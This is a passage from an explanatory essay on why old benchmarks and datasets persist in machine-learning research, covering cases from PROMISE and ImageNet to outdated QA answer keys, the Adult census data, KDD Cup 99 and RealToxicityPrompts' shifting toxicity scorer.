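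Menzies is describing his own project, which may affect his view of it, but other researchers have also found heavy reuse. Destefanis and colleagues audited a sample of defect-prediction papers and found that the PROMISE datasets dominated. They also found that researchers were slow to change their scoring rules. Of 97 papers, 38 still reported plain accuracy, which can be very misleading when bugs are rare. If 5% of a program's files have bugs, a system that calls every file clean is 95% accurate but finds none of the bugs.

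The alternatives are not clearly better. Menzies points to data from over 1,100 recent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Steffen Herbold, a member of PROMISE's steering committee, cautions that researchers now often collect such data as they need it, with little curation or validation. If he is right, researchers may keep using PROMISE partly because they reasonably prefer data whose faults they already know.

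A rejection rule is one way out of the coordination problem, because it makes everyone who submits to the journal switch at the same time. However, authors can submit elsewhere instead. In *SE Journals in 2036* (Menzies, Avgeriou and colleagues, 2026), editors of several software engineering journals complain that authors send rejected papers to another journal with minimal changes. Journals also give authors a reason to keep using old data. According to the companion website of the Automated SE Journal, a standard paper compares its new technique extensively with the prior state of the art. If the best earlier methods have scores only on old data, authors must either rerun those methods on newer data or use the old data.

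Menzies has since helped launch another repository, a collection of over 120 problems in which software engineers must trade off competing goals, such as speed and cost. Menzies, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *MOOT* that the collection could go through the same four phases. They have arranged faster publication in *Automated Software Engineering* for papers that use it. In the model above, this is a bonus for early switchers. A bonus of more than 2 would persuade even a lone researcher to switch, and the journal could withdraw it once over a third of the field had switched. If the bonus works, researchers will have the same reasons to stay with the new collection as they had to stay with PROMISE.

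### When "standard" replaces checking

Katz and Shapiro mention in a footnote that buyers may take a product's market share as a sign of its quality. Researchers seem to treat datasets the same way. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) argue that once people call a dataset "standard", they stop asking whether its labels mean what they appear to mean and whether it suits their purpose. There is no procedure for making a dataset standard. Usually the dataset was the first in its area or appeared in an influential paper, and other researchers then adopted it.

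The team looked at 15 papers that used MNIST and 15 that used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups in the 1990s. They found that only two of the papers, both using MNIST, analyzed whether the dataset suited the purpose. The team took the papers from the top results on Google Scholar and says this was not a systematic survey.

They then read some of the data. Of the first 100 messages labelled "alt.atheism", only 26 were about atheism. One was an argument about the causes of depression, and another commented on a book by Noam Chomsky. The label records where someone posted a message, not what the message is about. The dataset would be fine for a program that sorts messages into discussion groups, but it is a poor test of whether a system can recognise a topic. The team also checked the first 100 zeros in MNIST, and every one was a recognisable zero. Both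 datasets were standard, so their popularity could not have shown which one had labels that matched its contents.

Relying on a benchmark's name can even undermine comparability, the main reason for having a standard, because scores that look comparable may come from different data. There are three versions of 20 Newsgroups, with between 18,828 and 19,997 messages, and seven of the 15 papers did not specify which one they used. In the defect-prediction audit, about a third of the papers gave no link or specific reference to their data.

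### What continuity is worth

An old test that everyone has to report at least limits researchers' freedom to choose an evaluation that favours their method. Dehghani and colleagues describe the lack of a standard test in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, where authors choose their own datasets, data splits and metrics. In one case, the same methods changed rank when researchers used a different metric. The team warns that this slows progress and can create an illusion of it, because authors tend to find the setup that suits their method. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise write that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that fit its quirks, but that several competing ones let authors pick the one on which they do best.

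A stable test also lets researchers compare systems built years apart, including ones nobody can run any more. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) lists coordination and shared yardsticks as benefits of concentrating on a few benchmarks, but warns that concentration can encourage developers to over-optimise for them. Menzies, despite his complaints, sees a lasting use for public reference data. A researcher who has tested a method on a company's confidential records can repeat the demonstration on the public data, where others can check it.

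Old tests are also often cheap to use. The labels and software already exist, and a small group only has to run its own method because its rivals' scores are already published. A university team with one computer can still get a meaningful result on a small image dataset. If the field moves to a test that is expensive to run, that team may no longer be able to take part.

This argument depends on the test being cheap to do well on, and not all old tests are. Eriksson and colleagues report that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and warn that benchmarks that reward large amounts of data suit companies far better than universities. A poorly funded group can afford to run such a test but has little chance of getting a competitive score.

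## How an old test influences what gets built

Researchers who report scores on an old test usually also use those scores to decide what to build. When teams reuse a test adaptively, they usually publish the version that scored best on it. Other teams then start from that version because its score is the one they have to beat. They inherit all the design choices in it, including any that help only on that test.

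The developers of Inception, a family of image-recognition networks, used four training settings that developers of several other networks later adopted. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that these settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1% but were bad for another common use of the networks. Engineers often take a network trained on ImageNet, keep the features it has learned to detect, and train a simple classifier on them for a new task, such as telling flowers apart. The four settings harmed performance on these new tasks about as much as replacing the best network in the study with the worst. They mattered much less if engineers retrained the whole network. A team that looked only at ImageNet scores would have had no reason to drop the settings.

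### Whether gains on ImageNet carry over

The same study's main result was more reassuring. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, on 12 other image collections, including photographs of food, birds, cars and aircraft. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other collections was 0.99 when they kept the learned features fixed, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the networks by training them further on the new pictures. When they trained the same designs from scratch, the correlation fell to 0.55, though it was still 0.86 for the larger collections. So a team that picked its network by ImageNet score would usually have done well on these collections too.

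However, all 12 collections came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the exercise with pictures that people had gathered for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six such datasets. The weakest networks generally did worst. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, further gains made little difference on most of the datasets:

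| Images and task | Predicted gain from 10 more points on ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope images: identify proteins | 2.9 points | 0.26 |
| Camera traps: identify animals | 1.1 points | 0.17 |
| Skin lesions: detect melanoma | 0.5 points | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaves: diagnose disease | 0.2 points | 0.12 |
| Retinal photographs: grade eye disease | 0.1 points | 0.06 |
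| Satellite images: classify land use | 0.0 points | 0.05 |

We can learn little about ImageNet from the satellite result, because nearly every network already scored above 98.5% and had almost no room to improve. But on retinal photographs there was room to improve, and newer ImageNet designs still did not raise the score. Varying the colours and angles of the training pictures raised it by about 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With this and other changes to the training, the team's best networks reached 0.896, while the winner of a public competition on the same data had reached 0.936.

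Fang and colleagues tried to work out why their results differed from the earlier ones. The number of classes was probably not the reason, since CIFAR-10, one of the 12 web collections, has only ten classes and still showed a strong correlation in their own set-up. Training sets were similar in size in both studies, and network size didn't explain the difference either. The remaining possibility was the source of the pictures. By a standard statistical measure, the six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the web collections. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the microscope images look nothing like ImageNet and benefited the most.

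The correlations also exaggerate the contrast between the studies. Kornblith and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over 12 collections, which removes much of the noise, while each figure in the table covers one dataset. The small predicted gains are better evidence than the correlations. ImageNet accuracy seems to be a good guide to how a network will do on other web photographs, but a poor way to choose between two good networks for a specialised job.

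### Choosing text for language models

Developers of language models can't afford to train a full-size model on every collection of text they might use. Instead they train small trial models, score them on standard question sets and keep the text that gave the best results. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text through extensive trials against benchmarks.

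The question sets are often several years old. Common choices include ARC, a set of grade-school science questions from 2018; HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense; and MMLU. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, describes how such tests influenced DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. DCLM's makers trained a simple classifier to pick out web pages that resemble a set of good examples. They chose the examples by trying several candidates and comparing the resulting models on benchmarks. The best-scoring combination was posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, plus a set of questions and answers written for training chatbots. The makers of FineWeb, another public collection, had a language model judge the quality of pages, but used many of the same tests. Anyone who trains on these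 collections is using data that the tests helped select, even if they never run the tests themselves.

The Apple team also tried choosing training text directly to match the tests. They took training examples from ten standard benchmarks, the oldest from 2013, and ranked web pages by how closely each page resembled any of the examples. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the top tenth of the text. It averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on text chosen with DCLM's filter. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored lower than the DCLM model, at 44.2% compared with 46.3%.

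In smaller trials, the team targeted one benchmark at a time. A model trained on pages resembling HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. When the team targeted MMLU instead, the model scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the team targeted the benchmarks' training examples, and removing web text that overlapped with the test sets made almost no difference.

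This experiment used a more extreme procedure than most developers do. DCLM used benchmarks only to choose between a limited number of filters, and models trained on its text still did well on the 39 other tests. The more extreme experiment shows that the choice of test can strongly affect what a model learns, but ordinary trials probably have a smaller effect.

### Which old tests are useful for small trials

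A small trial is useful only if the training text that works best for small models also works best for large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were scored on ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. The study then checked, for each pair of collections, whether the one that scored higher with small models also scored higher at 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better collection for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

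The easier half of ARC gave reliable results with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for the full-size models, while HellaSwag needed far more than that. A few tests were hard to predict at any scale.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A useful test has to spread models out, and a model's score shouldn't jump around much during training. The paper defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last stretch of its training, divided by that model's average score. If models range from 30% to 40% and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10/0.5 = 20, because the averages roughly cancel. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often results from small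 models identified the right training text, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

Changing how a test is scored can improve this ratio. A small model may get almost every problem in a hard test wrong, which makes its accuracy useless for comparing training texts. But it still gives the correct answer some probability, which may rise with better training text. Heineman and colleagues also scored models by this probability, adjusted for the answer's length. The table compares the two methods. The first two columns of figures give the share of pairs that rank in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from models of up to 1 billion parameters.

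| Test | Pairs ranked correctly by usual score | Pairs ranked correctly by answer probability | Error in predicting the larger model's usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier half | 93.0% | 93.0% | 5.3% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% | 4.3% |
| ARC, harder half | 83.3% | 95.0% | 9.7% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% |

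GSM8K's usual score was no better than chance here, because its problems are too hard for models this small. Yet few developers of leading models still report it. A test can be too hard for a trial model even when it is too easy for the best systems, and some of the older, easier tests are the most informative at small sizes. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep using ARC or HellaSwag for trials, even if the scores are of little use for judging their finished products.

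Developers may not need all of an old test, either. Heineman and colleagues found that using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios led to the right choice of text slightly more often than using the full test. They also suggest that noisy subjects may be those with bad answer keys, but the link is weak. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 noisiest, and since MMLU has 57 subjects, about seven would be there by chance.

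These studies only examined whether a small model's score on a test predicts a large model's score on the same test, not whether a high score reflects anything useful. Scores could be perfectly predictable and still lead developers to choose the wrong training text. The models in the ranking comparisons were also far smaller than commercial ones, so the results may not hold at the largest sizes.

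### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without showing it the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. A developer might, for example, add many multiple-choice questions to the training text, or rewrite ordinary documents as questions and answers. Choosing training text because it improves benchmark results can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. The team considers training on the test task, unlike contamination, acceptable or at least unavoidable. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

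To see how much it matters, they scored 56 language models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so the team fitted this equation to separate the two effects:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing used to train it, and r is the accuracy of guessing. Below the threshold c, extra computing doesn't raise accuracy, and above it, accuracy rises with computing at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

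The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones much less, which left a small difference between them that was no longer statistically significant. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21 places. By the team's measure, the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

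A separate experiment makes it fairly clear that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from its format. MMLU lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. On ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually don't list the options and instead check which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on those two tests, but a large one appeared when the team rewrote them in MMLU's format. When the team scored MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this, since the questions stayed the same.

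The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may have learned some mathematics, which is what the test is meant to measure. Older and newer models scored equally after equal training on such problems, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on more of them. That doesn't mean their earlier lead wasn't real. A user who wants a model to solve word problems without further training would still be better off with a newer one.

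### Old questions in new tests

Replacing an old benchmark doesn't necessarily get rid of its questions. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, most of them recent. It found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and that 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark. (A later passage gives 38.2% for reuse of earlier benchmarks and human exams combined, probably by mistake, since the detailed results give that figure for exams and other existing sources alone.) The review excluded benchmarks that repackaged older ones with minimal changes, so the share of all new benchmarks that reuse data is probably higher.

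Reuse can carry over features that made sense only in the original setting. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from AIME questions doesn't test how well a model handles awkward numbers. Old questions are also more likely to be in training data already. But creators may correct reused questions or make them harder, and the 42.6% includes benchmarks whose creators did so. The review recommends that creators document their changes and report scores on both versions.

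### Whether a few tests can stand for general ability

An old test has more influence if people treat its score as a measure of something much broader than what it tests. Raji and colleagues argue that this happened with ImageNet and GLUE. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, later described it as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", and GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. People outside computer vision have cited rising ImageNet scores as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI.

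Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks that claim to test general ability to a museum in a children's book about the Muppet Grover. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are an odd assortment, including one for carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that any dataset is similarly finite and reflects the circumstances in which people made it. A test of general ability would need tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability, but benchmark creators mostly used what was easily available. DARPA's early speech tests avoided this problem because they measured the practical task that the agency wanted done.

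The argument gives good reason not to infer general ability from a high score alone. It doesn't show that the scores are useless, which Raji and colleagues explicitly do not claim, or that they fail to track broader abilities. Their position paper uses two case studies and doesn't measure how well scores on one test predict performance elsewhere. A finite test can be informative about performance outside it, as ImageNet was for other web photographs, but how far this extends has to be measured case by case.

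*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws on psychology to describe what evidence would show that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models. Those scores should also correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. If they don't, the benchmarks may be measuring something else that all the tests have in common.

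Two tests of the same skill can rank models differently when some models have had more practice with one kind of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The rankings matched much better after the researchers gave every model the same preparation, using a method that needs no separate training data. Some of the earlier differences between models probably reflected familiarity with each test's style of question.

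## Tests whose content no longer matches the world

Jiang and colleagues noticed that SelfAware still lists China as the most populous country. They measured how often the answers in factual tests go out of date and how much this distorts scores. They ran eight language models on the five question-answering benchmarks whose citations they had found were rising.

### Finding the outdated answers

The team looked only at time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change, such as who leads a country. They excluded questions whose answers are a matter of opinion, such as which medicine is best. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, classified every question three times, and the team used the majority result. Three people also checked 150 of the questions. The model had flagged all the time-sensitive ones in that sample, but about one in six of the questions it flagged were not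 time-sensitive.

The team then collected current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. Their software searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted an answer from the results. This worked for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, the software split the question into two to four smaller ones and searched Google until a model judged the evidence good enough, up to a limit of 15 searches. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate.

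Each time-sensitive question i has three answers to compare: the benchmark's recorded answer yᵢ, the current answer yᵢ*, and the model's answer ŷᵢ. In the formulas below, N is the number of time-sensitive questions, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of recorded answers that differ from the current ones:

DDS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*)

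The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and loses the point for it:

EMR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ)

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy by current facts minus its accuracy by the recorded answers:

TAG = (1/N) Σᵢ [1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ*) − 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

If a model answers India to the population question, its EMR and TAG each rise by one question. If it answers China, the benchmark marks it correct and its TAG falls by one question.

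By this method, between 24.19% and 63.78% of the time-sensitive items were outdated on July 19, 2025. The outdated share of each full benchmark, in the last column, is much smaller because most questions in all five have answers that don't change.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share of all questions | Outdated share of time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
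| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The highest and lowest figures, for BoolQ and Natural Questions, are probably mistakes. Both are identical to the paper's figures for Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by current facts on the same two benchmarks, and both conflict with the results for GPT-4o-mini. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where that answer contradicted the key. The key must still be right for the other 60.7%, so at most 39.3% can be outdated. On Natural Questions, the model matched only the current answer on 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions and only the key on another 11.0%, so at least 35% must be outdated. Outdated questions therefore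 make up at most 5.4% of BoolQ as a whole and at least 3.6% of Natural Questions. The other three figures agree with the rest of the results to within about a point.

The method can both overcount and undercount outdated items. About a tenth of the retrieved answers were wrong, and a wrong answer will usually differ from the key, which makes a sound item look outdated. A key that was wrong from the start can also make an item look outdated. The method may miss other outdated items because the search instructions allowed the model to accept evidence that was "not the most recent" if it gave a reasonable answer. The scores are good enough to show that the problem is real, but a difference of a few points between two benchmarks means little.

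### How an outdated key changes a ranking

More than half of the EMR figures were above 10%. GPT-4o-mini's were between 17% and 24% on all five benchmarks, so it was marked wrong for a correct answer on about one in five time-sensitive questions. This lowered its overall score by about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA, but by less than half a point on TriviaQA, which has few such questions.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that outdated tests penalize newer models more because those models were trained on more recent facts. This is plausible, but seven of their eight models came out within six months of each other, and the differences seem to depend more on the developer and the size of the model. Among the Qwen models, for instance, the larger ones gave answers that matched current facts more often.

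A model can also gain points by giving outdated answers, so an outdated answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60 of a test's 1,000 questions have outdated keys. Model A answers those 60 correctly by today's facts and gets 850 of the other 940 right. Model B gives the old answers to the 60 and gets 840 of the others right. The test scores B above A, 900 to 850, although A has 910 correct answers by today's facts and B has 840.

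| | Right on the 940 sound questions | Points on the 60 outdated ones | Score | Accuracy by today's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 850 | 0 | 85% | 91% |
| Model B | 840 | 60 | 90% | 84% |

Model B wins by 5 percentage points when it should lose by 7. The 60 items change the gap by 12 percentage points, twice their share of the test, because A loses a mark on each one and B gains one.

Real models fall between these extremes, since each knows some current facts and some old ones. Even so, on BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B beat Ministral-8B by 15.3 points when scored against the answer key but trailed it by 2.0 points when scored against current facts. These questions make up 13.8% of BoolQ, so the gap between the two models' overall scores changes by about 2.4 points. An error of that size could change the order of two closely matched models, but it wouldn't put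 a weak model ahead of a strong one.

### News from 1996

A test can also become outdated while its answers remain correct. CoNLL-2003 is a benchmark for marking names in English news articles and sorting them into people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous group. Its test articles are Reuters stories from December 1996. Time hasn't made the labels wrong, but developers want these systems to work on today's news, and a score on 1996 articles may be a poor guide to how well they do.

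Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a second test set from Reuters articles published between December 5 and 7, 2020. They matched the amount of text in the original test set and labelled the names by hand. To check that they were following the original labelling style, they mixed in old articles and relabelled those too, and their labels agreed closely with the originals. They then trained more than 20 systems on the original training data and scored each on both test sets.

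The table gives the percentage change in each system's F1 score from the 1996 articles to the 2020 ones, and its change in rank among 21 systems. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the system finds. The second column gives the approximate date of the latest general text used to train the system, or its word representations, before it was trained on names.

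| System | General text up to about | Change in F1 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | −20.3% | down 7 |
| ELMo | 2011 | −5.7% | down 7 |
| Flair | 2014 | −5.6% | down 7 |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | −2.0% | up 3 |
| T5 (large) | 2019 | −0.6% | up 11 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 2019 | +0.6% | up 3 |
| T5 (3 billion parameters) | 2019 | +0.7% | up 1 |
| LUKE | 2019 | +1.1% | no change |

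RoBERTa, several systems built on it (including LUKE), and the largest T5 did slightly better on the new articles than on the old ones, even though all had learned to mark names from articles more than 20 years old. Systems based on older designs, including some that had done very well on the original test, did worse on the new articles.

Liu and Ritter considered two explanations for the losses. Developers might have tuned their systems to the 1996 test set over the years, or the systems might have too little information about recent language and names. The evidence favours the second explanation, because nearly all systems did as well as before or better when they reshuffled the original articles into new training and test sets. Systems tuned to the original test set would be expected to do worse. However, Liu and Ritter had the resources to try only one reshuffle, and it may have produced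 an easier test.

They also retrained ELMo's general language component on news from 2016 to 2019. Its F1 rose from 87.1 to 90.8 on the 2020 articles and fell from 92.4 to 92.1 on the 1996 articles. Flair gained about a point on the new articles and lost about 1.6 on the old ones. A team using only the original test would therefore have rejected an update that improved both systems on current news.

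Training on recent text doesn't prevent the drop on its own. SciBERT was trained on scientific papers published up to about 2019, and its F1 was still 8.9% lower on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones. Larger models usually lost less than smaller ones of the same design. The old test also understated progress. On average, one extra point of F1 on the 1996 articles went with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 articles.

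### Incomes from 1994

The Adult dataset, which researchers use to study bias in income predictions, has problems that come from both its age and a choice its creators made at the start. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the University of California, Irvine's collection in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They meant it as a general test for learning algorithms, and the first paper to use it for fairness research appeared only in 2009. Using Google Scholar, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that more than 300 fairness papers had used it by 2021.

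Adult's documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could refer to several surveys. Ding and colleagues matched Adult's 48,842 rows against census records, one variable at a time, and identified the source as a supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. This gave them each person's actual income, which Adult leaves out, so they could see what would have happened if its creators had chosen a cutoff other than $50,000.

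In 1994, $50,000 was a high income. About 76% of people earned less, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program could therefore be right about 89% of women by predicting that all of them earned less than $50,000. A standard statistical model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. Researchers in this field usually worry about the opposite, that systems work worse for disadvantaged groups.

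Ding and colleagues then moved the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000 and tested three well-known methods for making predictions fairer. One common goal is demographic parity, in which a system predicts a high income for the same share of each group. Achieving it reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000, close to the median income at the time, than with one near $50,000. Papers that tested such methods only on Adult may have underestimated how much accuracy is lost in making predictions fairer.

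The meaning of a fixed dollar cutoff also changes as wages rise. In the comparable 2018 data that the team prepared, about 37% of people earned more than $50,000, compared with about 24% in 1994. The two groups are not defined in exactly the same way, but the share clearly rose. A system trained on Adult has learned to identify people who were well paid by 1994 standards, a much narrower group than those who earn more than $50,000 now.

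To replace Adult, the team built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The direct substitute is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, though researchers can choose other cutoffs. The others are to predict whether a person has a job, has public health insurance, has moved within the last year or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The data covers 2014 to 2018, with separate files for every state and Puerto Rico.

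The team also used these files to test how much the age of the data matters. Measures of fairness were more stable from year to year than accuracy, but they varied a great deal between states. The comparison covers only five years, so it can't show that data from 1994 is still good enough. But it suggests that someone who replaces Adult with a newer national dataset and applies the results to a single state may still be badly misled.

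### Network attacks from the 1990s

Ageing is especially hard to avoid in intrusion detection, where software examines network traffic for signs of an attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, explain that normal traffic changes as people connect new kinds of devices and write new applications, and that attackers change their methods, often to get past the detectors. Unlike a picture of a cat in image recognition, which will always show a cat, traffic that is harmless today may be part of an attack later.

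Yet one of the field's best-known benchmarks, KDD Cup 99, comes from a 1998 DARPA programme. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded about nine weeks of traffic on a network built to resemble one at a US Air Force base. This produced over 4.8 million records, each with 41 measurements, such as the number of bytes sent. *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) lists problems unrelated to the dataset's age, including artificial traffic and records that appear in both the training and test data.

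In 2009, researchers at the University of New Brunswick released a cleaned and rebalanced version called NSL-KDD, according to IEEE's *NSL-KDD*, a reference page on the dataset. It is harder because it gives more weight to examples that simple detectors miss. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) reports that detectors still do badly on the rarest attacks. The corrections also did not update the traffic, which still dates from 1998 because NSL-KDD is a selection of the original records.

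Researchers knew about these faults early on. *Application of Data Mining to Network Intrusion Detection* (2010) compares algorithms on KDD Cup 99 and then says that its authors "strongly discourage its further use". They explain that they used it because they needed a baseline to compare their work with everyone else's, which is the coordination problem that keeps people on old tests.

Sixteen years later, estimates of how many researchers still use the data vary widely. Of 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023, Goldschmidt and Chudá found that three used NSL-KDD and one used KDD Cup 99. In most of the papers, the researchers had collected their own data. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari et al., 2026) covered 99 studies from 2019 to early 2025, including work on malware and phishing, and counted NSL-KDD ten times.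 *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) reviewed 44 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found NSL-KDD among the three most used datasets. *A Systematic Literature Review on Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ahmed, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that most of its 125 papers from 2022 to 2025 still use datasets such as KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD.

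These reviews covered different kinds of papers, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Reviewers at the leading conferences are stricter, so authors there have more reason to avoid data with well-known flaws. Even so, this doesn't easily explain how the share could be under a tenth in one sample and over half in another, so the claim of a majority deserves some caution. A more careful conclusion is that papers at the leading conferences have largely stopped using the old data, but it remains common elsewhere.

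The most popular datasets are now CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, but they are getting old too, dating from 2017 and 2015. Parlanti and Catania found that these two and NSL-KDD mostly contain the last stage of an attack, when the intruder is already disrupting systems or destroying data. Detectors trained on them learn to recognise an attack when much of the damage is done, which would be a weakness even if the data were new.

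### RealToxicityPrompts and its changing judge

A benchmark's scoring rule can change while its questions stay the same. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, tests whether language models produce offensive text. It uses about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut in two. A model gets the first half and continues it. The Perspective API, an online service that rates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion, then scores the continuation from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as toxic.

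The company behind the service retrains it from time to time and doesn't announce every change. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the original sentences through it again, unchanged, for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The creators had chosen the sentences so that 25,000 fell into each quarter of the scale, but the most toxic quarter now held only 5,228.

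This undermines the main reason for staying with an old test, which is comparison with earlier scores. A researcher who scores a new model today but copies older models' scores from a 2020 paper will make the new model look less toxic than the older ones, even if it writes the same things. Pozzobon and colleagues found this problem in published work. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, scored 33.2% for its worst outputs when it came out, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later.

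It also affected HELM, a leaderboard that adds new language models as they appear. HELM had scored each of its 37 models when the model was added and kept that score. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved text in April 2023, but the measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. An OpenAI model called text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. The least toxic models were barely affected.

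Researchers can repair such comparisons if someone has kept all the text, because scoring it again on the same day puts old and new models on the same scale. But rescoring can't recover differences between models that the prompts no longer reveal. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* says that by 2023 the benchmark could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, and that researchers still used it widely beyond 2024.

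### When old content does no harm

Whether old content matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. A school word problem with an outdated price for eggs still tests arithmetic just as well. For software meant to mark names in a newspaper archive from the 1990s, the original CoNLL-2003 articles are a better test than the new ones.

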